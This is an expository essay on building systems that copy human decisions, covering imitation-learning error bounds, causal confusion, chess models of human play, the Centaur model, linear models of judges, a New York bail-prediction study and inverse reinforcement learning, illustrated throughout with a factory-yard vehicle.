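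extra cost ≤ 8 × R × log(2 × P / δ) / n

R is the maximum total cost of a trip, P is the number of policies the engineers are choosing among, δ is the risk they accept of the guarantee failing, and n is the number of recorded trips. With a million candidate policies, a 5% chance of failure, 10,000 trips and R = 100, the extra cost is at most about 1.4. If trips were twice as long, this bound would rise to about 2.8, whereas the older bound would quadruple.

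The guarantee has three conditions. The copy must use the same rule at every step, as nearly all modern networks do. The person must always act the same way in the same situation, and one of the candidate policies must match hers exactly. A human driver meets neither of the last two conditions. If her choices vary at random, the number of trips needed can again grow with the square of their length, and Foster and colleagues proved that asking her questions does not help in general.

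In their experiments, neural networks copied other neural networks of the same design, so an exact match was always possible. Error did not grow with the length of the task for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error grew strongly in similar tasks where the copy saw only part of the situation, and suggested that this was due to the lack of an exact match more than to a shortage of recordings. The yard vehicle is more like the second case, because a vehicle with only cameras cannot hear a forklift reversing behind a wall, as the driver can.

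Random slips in the recordings cause even more trouble if engineers want to copy the underlying policy without the slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from recordings needs a number of recordings that grows exponentially with the length of the task. A likely reason is that if the driver slips at 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of her 100-step trips contain no slip. The paper's solution is similar to DAgger's. The expert, who still slips, responds to the situations that the copy gets into.

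Steering is also a continuous action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors in copying such actions can grow exponentially whatever the training method. It recommends having the copy commit to several actions at a time, and collecting recordings in which something has pushed the expert off course. The walking figure also has continuous controls but showed no such growth, so this worst case is not the usual one. The yard's engineers could still easily follow the second recommendation by having the driver start some trips badly placed and recording how she recovers.

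### Braking because the brake light is on

A copy can also go wrong by relying on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that learns to drive from images taken inside a car. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an almost perfect sign of braking, so the network learns to brake when it is on. The network predicts the driver's actions very well on trips it has never seen. But when it drives by itself and there is a pedestrian ahead, the light is off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake and the car hits the pedestrian. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on seeing the pedestrian, and it drives well.

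Extra information can make a system that copies a person's decisions perform worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in several simple games by adding a number to the screen that gave the player's previous action. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the copy trained with the number predicted the expert's moves better than the copy trained without it, but played worse.

Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The networks were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That network had the lower prediction error on held-out recordings (0.83 against 0.99). When driving, however, it went about half as far, needed rescuing more than twice as often, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely. Choosing between the networks by their accuracy on held-out recordings would have selected the worse driver.

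More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the light and the braking go together in all of them. Someone has to separate the two, for example by switching the light on and seeing whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues automated a version of this. They trained one network that could work with any selection of its inputs hidden, then looked for situations in which hiding different inputs led to different actions. Asking the expert about those situations identified the right inputs with far fewer questions than DAgger needed. Where no expert was available, they had the network play with different selections hidden and kept the inputs that scored well.

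The driver could be slowing at the empty crossing because of the painted stripes, the parked trailers or the place itself. Engineers could move the trailers for a week and see what she does. This would show what she responds to, but not whether she is right to respond to it.

Causal confusion remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recurring forms, such as cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually stayed stopped, and robots that repeat their last action. Each form has needed its own fix, and none has been shown to work on another form. One recent attempt, *GABRIL* (2025), uses records of where people were looking to guide the network towards the cues that mattered to them. Gaze records would at least rule out the dashboard light, since a driver does not need to look at it before braking.

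### Chess players, blunders included

Chess shows how closely a model can copy people's decisions when many of them are recorded. Websites store hundreds of millions of games, every player has a rating, and chess engines, which are far stronger than any human, can identify the players' mistakes.

Weakening a strong chess engine does not make it play like a weak human, because its errors differ from the ones people make. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited how far ahead the engine Stockfish could look. The limited versions chose the same move as a human player 33 to 41% of the time. The strongest versions matched the players' moves most often, even when the players were fairly weak.

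The researchers then built Maia, which uses the network design of the game-playing program AlphaZero but learns from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, and used each to predict the move a human was most likely to play. They left out the usual search through future moves because it made the predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. The best versions matched more than 52% of human moves, and each version did best on players with ratings close to those in its training games. Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero.

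Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared Maia and its successors on the same 884,049 positions from online games.

| Model | Design | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | A separate network for each band of ratings | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | One network for all ratings, using only the current position | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | Reads the game as a sequence of moves and searches ahead | 55.9% |
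| Maia-3 (2026) | One network for all ratings, using the last eight positions | 57.1% |

Predicting 57% of moves is a good result, because a typical position offers at least 20 legal moves. No model could reach 100%, since a player who met the same position twice might choose a different move the second time.

Newer systems have also improved in ways these percentages don't measure. The separate Maia networks were often inconsistent, predicting that players at one level would find the right move, those at the next would miss it, and those above would find it again. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that the predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2. Allie, described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also copies how long people think and when they resign. In online games against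 players of widely varying strength, its playing level was on average within 49 rating points of its opponent's, which is close to an even match.

Chess models predict moves better when they are given the game's history. *Otter* (2026), a model that uses earlier moves and the players' clocks, matched 55.2% of moves, against 47.6% for a version that saw only the position. In the driving experiment, history made the copy worse. Much of this difference probably comes from how the models were tested. A chess model predicts the next move in a game that people are playing, so it never has to continue from its own errors. Move matching is therefore the same kind of test on which the worse driver scored better in Wang's experiment.

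Copying one player is harder. According to the review in *Matilda* (2026), further training on a single player's games improved Maia's accuracy by 4 to 5 points but required at least 5,000 games, while a newer method, Maia4All, needs about 20. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports a gain of only half a point from training Maia-2 further on individuals, and interprets this partly as a sign that move matching is a poor measure of personal style. Twenty games contain only several hundred decisions, which the yard driver makes in a shift. But Maia4All starts from a model trained on millions of other games, and nobody has such a collection for factory yards.

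### Centaur and the dispute about it

Centaur is an attempt to copy human choices in general. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. In one experiment, participants are told how many leaves and branches a tree has, then press one key to plant it or another to reject it, and Centaur has to predict which key they press. The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), reports that the collection covers 160 experiments, more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The experiments range from gambling to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*.

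Centaur predicted people's choices better than the existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also did well on participants and kinds of task that were not in its training data. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, and most of the dispute about Centaur is over that claim.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions given to participants. They chose the four tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to press J every time. If Centaur used the instructions, it should have done badly without them and always answered J when told to. Its predictions got worse, but they were still more accurate than those of the psychological models on all four tasks. On two of the tasks, this was true even when Liu and Ding deleted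 everything except the list of keys pressed. They concluded that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice. If so, it has something in common with the robots that repeat their last action.

The test with the false instruction to press J every time is weaker than it looks, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices, which plainly didn't follow that instruction. A good predictor of that person should have ignored it. The result with only the keys remaining is harder to dismiss, though it shows that a shortcut exists without showing that Centaur relies on it alone.

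Other critics object to treating accurate prediction as explanation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves very implausibly when experimenters change a task slightly or give absurd instructions. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition that could fit any sufficiently regular data, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about inferring a shared mechanism from matching behaviour.

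An engineer who only wants a copy can reasonably settle for prediction while conditions stay the same. But when the foreman shouts "use the ramp behind building C", the driver changes her route at once, while a copy that predicts her route from her last fifty trips goes to the old ramp. The critics' tests with altered instructions therefore matter to engineers as well as to psychologists.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes several successors to Centaur that widen the training data: Be.FM adds behavioural science literature, Socrates adds large social surveys, and HumanLLM adds social media text. GeCCo, another successor, instead has a language model write short programs that describe how people choose. These programs predicted choices at least as well as Centaur, and people can read them. They may be more useful for a system that has to copy people's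 judgement without their mistakes, because an engineer can look for the line that produces a mistake.

### A faithful copy repeats mistakes

Maia is supposed to blunder when it imitates a weak player, but the same training would also cause unwanted blunders in a delivery vehicle. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside Maia-2 when it copies a mistake. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating.

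So Maia-2 still represents the threat internally when it plays the blunder. Jiao and colleagues next retrained only its final layer, which turns the internal state into a move. At the lowest ratings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The figure does not apply to chess in general, because they had picked positions that Maia-2 could already solve at its highest setting. But it shows that a model that copies people can hold the information for a better decision than the one it makes.

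This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a copy without starting again. But the retraining required the right moves, which a chess engine can supply, and the yard has no such engine. The result also means that a copy can reproduce a mistake without its cause. A beginner often loses a piece because they haven't seen the threat, but a copy of that beginner may lose it for a different reason. Engineers who want to know why the driver brakes late therefore can't assume that the copy does so for the same reason.

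A system that copies a person's decisions leaves out some of that person's mistakes without being corrected. If a driver brakes late on one approach in ten, a vehicle that copies her and always takes the action it rates most likely will brake on time at every approach. Simple linear models of human judges can outperform the judges for much the same reason. But if the driver underestimates her stopping distance with a full load and brakes late nine times in ten, the vehicle will brake late every time.

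## Removing errors that statistics can detect

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how a model of a person's judgements can remove noise from those judgements, even when nobody knows any of the right answers. Engineers who also want to remove bias need records of how past decisions turned out, and those records have gaps that are easy to overlook.

### A formula for the driver's judgement

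Suppose engineers want to model how far from the loading bay the driver starts to brake. Over a few hundred approaches, they log her speed, the weight of her load, how wet the ground is and the distance at which she braked. They then use linear regression to find the numbers a, b, c and d that bring

distance = a + b × speed + c × load + d × wetness

as close as possible to the distances she chose. The numbers b, c and d are her weights, which show how much each cue changes her braking. She never follows the formula exactly, and engineers who replace her with it keep her weights and drop her deviations.

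*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) explains why such a formula can judge better than the person it came from. People who are bored, tired, ill or distracted judge the same case differently from one day to the next, which can only make them less accurate. A formula gives the same answer every time, but it loses any good judgement that a weighted sum can't express. For example, if the driver rightly leaves more extra room for a heavy load on wet ground than the two would call for separately, the formula misses part of that. It is more accurate than she is only if her inconsistency causes more error than the judgement it leaves out.

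### When the formula beats the person

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this comparison exact. Researchers fit two formulas to the same cues, one to predict a person's judgements and one to predict the true outcomes. They call the person the judge, whatever her job. The two formulas are related to the judge's accuracy by the equation

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

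Every letter is a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcomes.
- Rs is how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict her judgements.
- G is how closely the predictions of the two formulas agree, and so how good her weights are.
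- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she tends to be right when she departs from her own formula.

If the formula replaces the judge, Rs becomes 1, the second half of the equation disappears, and the accuracy is G × Re. Goldberg subtracted one accuracy from the other and found that the formula wins when

G × Re × (1 − Rs) > C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

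The left side is what the judge loses by departing from her weights, and the right side is what she gains when a departure improves her judgement.

Goldberg tested this on judgements that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and all had a clear diagnosis to check the ratings against. The task looked like a hard case for a weighted sum, because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns across the scores.

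For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The equation gives the psychologist an accuracy of 0.29, with 0.24 from the weights and about 0.05 from the departures. Goldberg measured 0.28, and the small difference comes from rounding and from averaging over 29 people. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, and good departures raised it by less than 0.05.

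The formula did better than its own psychologist in 86% of cases. It still did so when Goldberg built the formulas from half of the patients and tested them on the other half. When he built them from only a tenth of the patients, the formulas did better in 72% of the comparisons. None of the formulas was very accurate, though. An existing diagnostic rule that adds three of the scores and subtracts two reached 0.44, better than the best psychologist (0.39) and the best of Goldberg's formulas (0.43).

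Modelling did not help when Goldberg treated the psychologists as a panel and averaged their 29 ratings of each patient. The panel's accuracy was 0.35 and its formula's was 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the noise, raising Rs to 0.89, so the formula had little left to remove. C had also risen to 0.13, probably because a departure from the formula survives averaging only if many psychologists make it, and these shared departures, which the formula discards, were more often right.

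The panel also beat the typical psychologist's formula, so if the factory has several good drivers, averaging their braking distances may work better than modelling one of them. However, all of the drivers would have to judge every case.

### Why the exact weights hardly matter

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of whether the formula works because it captures the judge's expertise. Dawes and a colleague replaced the judges' weights with random ones, fixing only whether each cue should count for or against. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of five tasks, and also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average accuracy of each method.

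| Task | Judge | Judge's formula | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
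| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights beat the judges' in all five tasks. In three of the tasks, equal weights also beat weights fitted to the true outcomes, because the researchers had data on only about a hundred students for the fitting. Dawes thought fitted weights were worth using only with at least 15 to 20 cases per cue.

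This is because formulas with quite different weights mostly put cases in a similar order. If two unrelated cues, X and Y, are measured on the same scale, and one person uses X + 2Y while another uses 2X + Y, their answers still correlate at 0.80. Even the wrong kind of formula can do well. The experimenters had computed the value of each ellipse by multiplying its features, and formulas that only added them still beat the people.

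The judge, then, contributes mostly by choosing the cues and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the details the doctors had recorded did.

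An engineer who wants accurate decisions but has no record of outcomes should therefore consider equal weights before modelling anyone's judgement. There is less reason to use equal weights if the vehicle is meant to decide as the driver would, because the formula uses her cues but ignores how much weight she gives each one. Two formulas whose results correlate at 0.80 can still disagree about many individual cases.

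Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of judges' formulas. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers to say which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average the officers were right about 74% of the firms and their formulas about 72%. Goldberg pointed out that several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, rescaled them and fitted the formulas again. This time 72% of the formulas beat their officers, whereas in Libby's version 77% of the officers had beaten their formulas. So the method isn't quite automatic, since someone has to put the cues into a form that a weighted sum can use. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right about 80% of the firms.)

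### How much accuracy the method adds

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the lens model with data from many studies. He concluded that replacing judges with formulas fitted to their own judgements, which psychologists call bootstrapping, improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. If that is right, engineers can use bootstrapping without testing it where they have no outcomes to check against, which is where they need it most.

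Later reviews support the conclusion that the gain is common but small. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks and conditions. On average, the judges' accuracy was 0.55 and their formulas' accuracy was 0.64. The advantage was smaller for people with more expertise, for people who had been able to learn the task, and where judges had to work out the cues themselves instead of receiving them as numbers, all of which apply to the yard driver.

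*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covered only tasks that resembled real decisions and gave the judges no feedback. The formulas did better than the judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error that included zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann did not consider the difference between experts and novices clearly established. Still, modelling an experienced driver would probably bring very little gain.

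Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for three cities: one in the United States, one elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern hemisphere. In a preregistered analysis, they replaced each person's twelve estimates for a city with a smooth curve fitted to them. This reduced the average error of people working unaided by 0.75 degrees Fahrenheit, from about 16. The benefit was largest for southern cities, which people knew least about, and there was no clear benefit for American ones.

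Hardy and colleagues also let half of the participants look at the temperature curve of an American city of their choice before answering. Their average error was 3.4 degrees lower, so even this rough outside information helped more than four times as much as smoothing the answers to make them consistent.

The southern cities also show that smoothing can't correct a mistaken belief. The researchers suspected that some participants would forget that July is winter in Sydney. Such a person's estimates rise towards July when they should fall, and a curve fitted to them is smoother but still upside down. The psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, in a 1965 passage that Goldberg quotes, warned that if judges share a misconception about a cue, a model of them will give it the wrong weight too. If the yard driver allows too little for a full load, c is too small in her formula. Adding more drivers to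 the data won't correct it if they all learned on lighter trucks.

### Bail decisions in New York

Engineers can detect a shared bias if they know how the decisions turned out. The best-known attempt to correct people's decisions this way involves court judges. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court.

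In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released had missed a court date. The researchers trained a program on part of the records to predict missed court dates from the charge and the defendant's criminal record and age. The program combined many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier ones had left. They tested it on about 111,000 cases not used in training.

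The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed a court date, so the program's prediction of high risk was correct. This doesn't yet prove that the judges made a mistake, because they may have known the risk and thought it didn't justify jail.

To find out, the researchers compared lenient judges with stricter ones. The court's schedule largely determined which judge heard a case, so both kinds saw similar defendants. A strict judge who ranks defendants correctly should jail everyone a lenient judge would jail and then add the riskiest of the rest. The most lenient fifth of the judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. All of the extra people in jail could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The others came from across the range of risk,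 including people who were very likely to return to court.

These extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9%. If the judges had jailed people in the program's order, they could have achieved the same reduction with 2.8 percentage points of extra detentions. A different tolerance for risk can't explain the gap, because even a judge who tolerates more risk should jail the riskiest people first.

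Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the program ranked every defendant. The journal version, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), reports that missed court dates would fall by up to 24.7% with the same share of people in jail, or the share in jail would fall by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates. The working paper reports smaller reductions, of 18.8% and 24.5%, for 151,461 defendants in 40 large counties across the country, where the program also had to predict new arrests.

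Part of this gain did not require data on outcomes. A second program was trained to predict what the judges would decide, much as Goldberg had done with the psychologists, but without data on who came back to court. Jailing people in the order given by this "predicted judge" achieved with 4.7 percentage points of extra detentions what the stricter judges achieved with 6.6, which is half of the improvement that the risk program made. Measured instead by the drop in missed court dates from the same number of detentions, it was about a third. So inconsistency seems to account for between a third and a half of what these judges could have gained.

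Averaging many judges' decisions may be part of why the predicted judge does better, but programs trained on a single judge's decisions also beat the real judges. The judges had seen the defendants' clothes and manner in court, which the records left out, and on average this extra information made their decisions worse.

A program that predicts judges' decisions will still reproduce the biases that judges share. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of the judges' decisions rather than from differences in risk. A program that predicted those decisions perfectly would have the same disparate impact.

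### Missing outcomes for decisions nobody took

Nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court. The simulated program releases some of these defendants, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of defendants with similar records whom judges had released. But judges also see things that the records omit.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an invented example. Suppose that young defendants with gang tattoos often miss court, that judges know this and always jail them, and that the records don't mention tattoos. Outcomes are then known only for young defendants without tattoos. A program trained on these outcomes would underestimate the risk that young defendants pose as a group and recommend releasing the ones with tattoos.

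The yard has the same problem. Suppose the driver takes a short cut between two sheds only when the ground is firm. She can feel this through the steering, but the cameras can't detect it. She avoids the short cut when the ground is soft, so every recorded trip goes well. Engineers who trained a vehicle on those outcomes would find the short cut safe, and the vehicle would get stuck there after a week of rain.

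In the bail study, comparing lenient and strict judges avoids most of the problem, because the lenient judges had released everyone the comparison adds to the jail, so their outcomes are known. The comparison would mislead if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risks. In that case, a program trained on the people they released should have underestimated the risk of people released by stricter judges, and it did not.

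For the full simulation, they worked out a worst case by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. Even then, 58% of the reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained. That means about 14% fewer missed court dates or about 19% fewer people in jail. This is strong evidence that the gain isn't an artefact of the missing outcomes, though its size is still quite uncertain.

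The worst-case assumption is informative mainly because lenient judges release so many people that few outcomes are missing. If the yard driver slows at the empty crossing on every trip, nobody has seen what happens when she doesn't, and assuming the worst would just mean copying her. The engineers could look for other drivers who don't slow, the equivalent of more lenient judges. If the roster assigns drivers to shifts more or less at random, the engineers could use those drivers' near misses at the crossing to estimate how much slowing reduces the risk. This would take many trips, because near misses are much rarer than missed court dates.

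### Aims that nobody measured

A program can also outperform a judge at only part of what she was trying to do. Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem omitted payoff bias. They chose bail because the law gave judges a single narrow aim, and they warned against applying the same argument to sentencing. A sentencing judge may care about deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of a new crime, so her sentences aren't necessarily wrong just because a program predicts new crimes better than she does.

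Whatever the law says, bail judges may also have other aims, most likely preventing violence. But the defendants most likely to miss court were also more likely to commit other offences, and ranking defendants by their risk of missing court would have cut new arrests for violent crimes by 15%. A model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would have cut those crimes by 57% and still done better than the judges on court attendance.

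Judges might also want to avoid making racial disparities worse. The program did not use race, and the share of jailed defendants who were minorities rose only slightly under it, from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers required the program to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage.

Kleinberg and colleagues could not test every aim in this way. A judge may release a man because he would otherwise lose his job, or because he looks after his children, and the data contained neither fact. As indirect evidence, they pointed to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges moved towards the guidelines. The argument is that judges who were already weighing everything they cared about correctly would have ignored the guidelines.

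Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received a program's recommendation in some cases and not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 50%. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can say that she followed the official advice. A judge who thinks like this wants to avoid blame, which court records don't show, and she may follow a guideline without believing that her earlier decisions were mistaken.

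*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) makes a more cautious case against the judges. Its method allows for a judge having aims and information that researchers can't see, and counts her as making systematic mistakes only if nobody who predicted accurately could have made the decisions on record. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) describes applying the method to the same New York data. Courthouse News quotes Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes about risk.

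Kleinberg and colleagues had found that their program beat every one of the 25 busiest judges. Rambachan's figure of 20% measures something different. It is the minimum share of judges whose decisions can't be explained by any reasonable assumption about hidden aims or information, so the remaining judges may also have made errors.

### Whether the corrected system still decides as the judge would

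Removing noise from a judge's decisions does not change her policy. If she saw two identical cases that she had decided differently, she would probably admit that one decision was wrong, though she might not agree with the formula about which one was right.

Correcting the judge's decisions from outcomes goes much further. The risk program uses none of her weights, so it would be the same if she had weighed the cues quite differently. It shares only an aim with her, and in New York the law set that aim. The program decides as she would if she wanted only to get people back to court and knew the odds far better than she does. This reference human is a heavily idealised version of the judge, and whether it still represents her depends on whether she would accept the corrections.

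People sometimes clearly would want their errors corrected. A yard driver who saw from a chart that she overshoots the line with every full load would want to brake earlier, because she never meant to overshoot. A judge who learned that she had jailed a man with a 5% risk and released one with a 60% risk might be just as embarrassed, or she might explain that she released the second man because he had a sick child at home.

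Judges in New York can now accept or reject such advice in every case. The current tool scores each defendant on eight factors, which its designers chose after analysing 1.6 million cases (New York City Criminal Justice Agency, *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment*, 2026). Like Kleinberg's program, it predicts only whether people will return to court, but its score is simple enough for anyone to work out by hand. The formula is public, and defendants can inspect and challenge their own assessments (New York City Criminal Justice Agency, *Release Assessment*). Kleinberg and colleagues found that their decision trees gained about 25% more than a standard regression did, which gives a rough idea of how much may be lost by using such a simple, open formula.

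The judges often disagree with the tool. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, which covers 251,917 court appearances from 2021 to 2023, reports that the tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025) reports that the figure was nearly 80% for felonies, but that judges followed this recommendation only about half the time for non-violent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones.

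Some of these disagreements probably reflect an aim that the tool doesn't score. A judge who is more reluctant to release people charged with violence, for example, is probably thinking about possible future victims. Other disagreements look more like bias. One of the researchers told Hell Gate, for its article *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, that judges are more likely to ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant is Black. It is hard to tell which kind is more common from the rate of disagreement alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a method for measuring whether judges who overrule a program add information it lacked or bring back the mistakes it was supposed to remove.

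The decision judges make has also changed since Kleinberg and colleagues collected their data. *Deterrence Effects* explains that a 2020 reform made most defendants in New York State ineligible for money bail or detention, so judges now choose between releasing them with supervision and releasing them without it. A judge who rejects the tool's advice may only be asking someone to report to a caseworker. A program trained on the old decisions and outcomes would still produce an accurate-looking ranking of who should go to jail, but it would include many people whom judges can no longer legally send there.

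The yard's engineers can correct the driver's braking with a full load, because overshooting the line is recorded and she has no reason to want it. She also slows at the empty crossing. If the engineers score the vehicle on collisions and delivery times, and nobody has stepped out there in the years on record, the vehicle will learn to drive straight through. That appears to remove a habit that wastes time, but if she slowed because people in the yard feel safer when trucks do, the engineers have overruled her, and they could not tell from their outcome data.

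## Telling a mistake from a preference

New York's bail judges had an aim set by law, and court records showed which defendants returned to court. Engineers often have neither a set aim nor a record of outcomes. Suppose the yard driver usually takes the perimeter road to building C, although the road between the sheds is a minute quicker. She may want to keep away from the people who walk along the quicker road. She may wrongly believe that it is still closed for repairs. Or she may avoid it because her friends take their breaks beside it and she knows she would stop to talk.

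If she takes the long way to protect pedestrians, the vehicle should too. Otherwise it should take the short road, because it can have an up-to-date map and has nobody to talk to. The records look the same whatever her reason, as they do when she slows at the empty crossing, so the engineers need another way to separate what she wants from how well she pursues it.

### Working back from actions to aims

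Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's preferences from their actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error which actions score well. The inverse method starts from recorded actions and looks for a reward function that would make them sensible. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, but economists had been using a closely related method since the 1980s.

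If engineers know how the driver weighs a minute's delay against a risk to pedestrians, they can work out which route she would take after the site's roads have moved. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

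People don't always pick the best option, so most of these methods assume that they pick better options more often. The usual formula, called softmax or Boltzmann rationality, is

probability of an action = exp(value of that action / σ) / (sum of exp(value / σ) over all the available actions)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the rewards the person expects to follow from it, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. For two actions A and B, the formula can be turned round to give

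value of A − value of B = σ × log(probability of A / probability of B)

If the driver takes the long way on nine trips in ten, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so she values the long way about 2.2σ more than the short road. If the extra minute lowers the long way's value to her by 1σ, something about the short road must lower its value by about 3.2σ. Engineers could look for it by checking whether she takes the short road more often when nobody is walking there.

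Several reward functions can fit the driver's choices even if she makes no systematic mistakes. Suppose one model adds 5 points when she turns left at the gate and subtracts 5 when she leaves the lane that the turn leads to. These points cancel on every trip, so the model predicts the same driving as it would without them. If contractors then make the left turn lead somewhere else, the model still adds 5 points for the turn but no longer subtracts 5 afterwards, so it predicts pointless left turns. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments removes this kind of ambiguity, apart from a constant added to every reward. The yard's engineers could therefore deal with it by recording the driver before and after the layout changes.

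Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. The softmax formula allows for random slips, but it treats whatever a person chooses most often as what they value most. A driver who wrongly thinks the short road is closed will look like one who dislikes it. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit will look like someone who is happy to smoke. Rawat and Rust note that researchers have done relatively little to adapt these methods to people who aren't perfectly rational.

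### The vegetarian café and the doughnut shop

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) made an early attempt to tell mistakes from preferences in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They modelled people who may have false beliefs and may give in to temptation, and inferred these failings together with the people's preferences.

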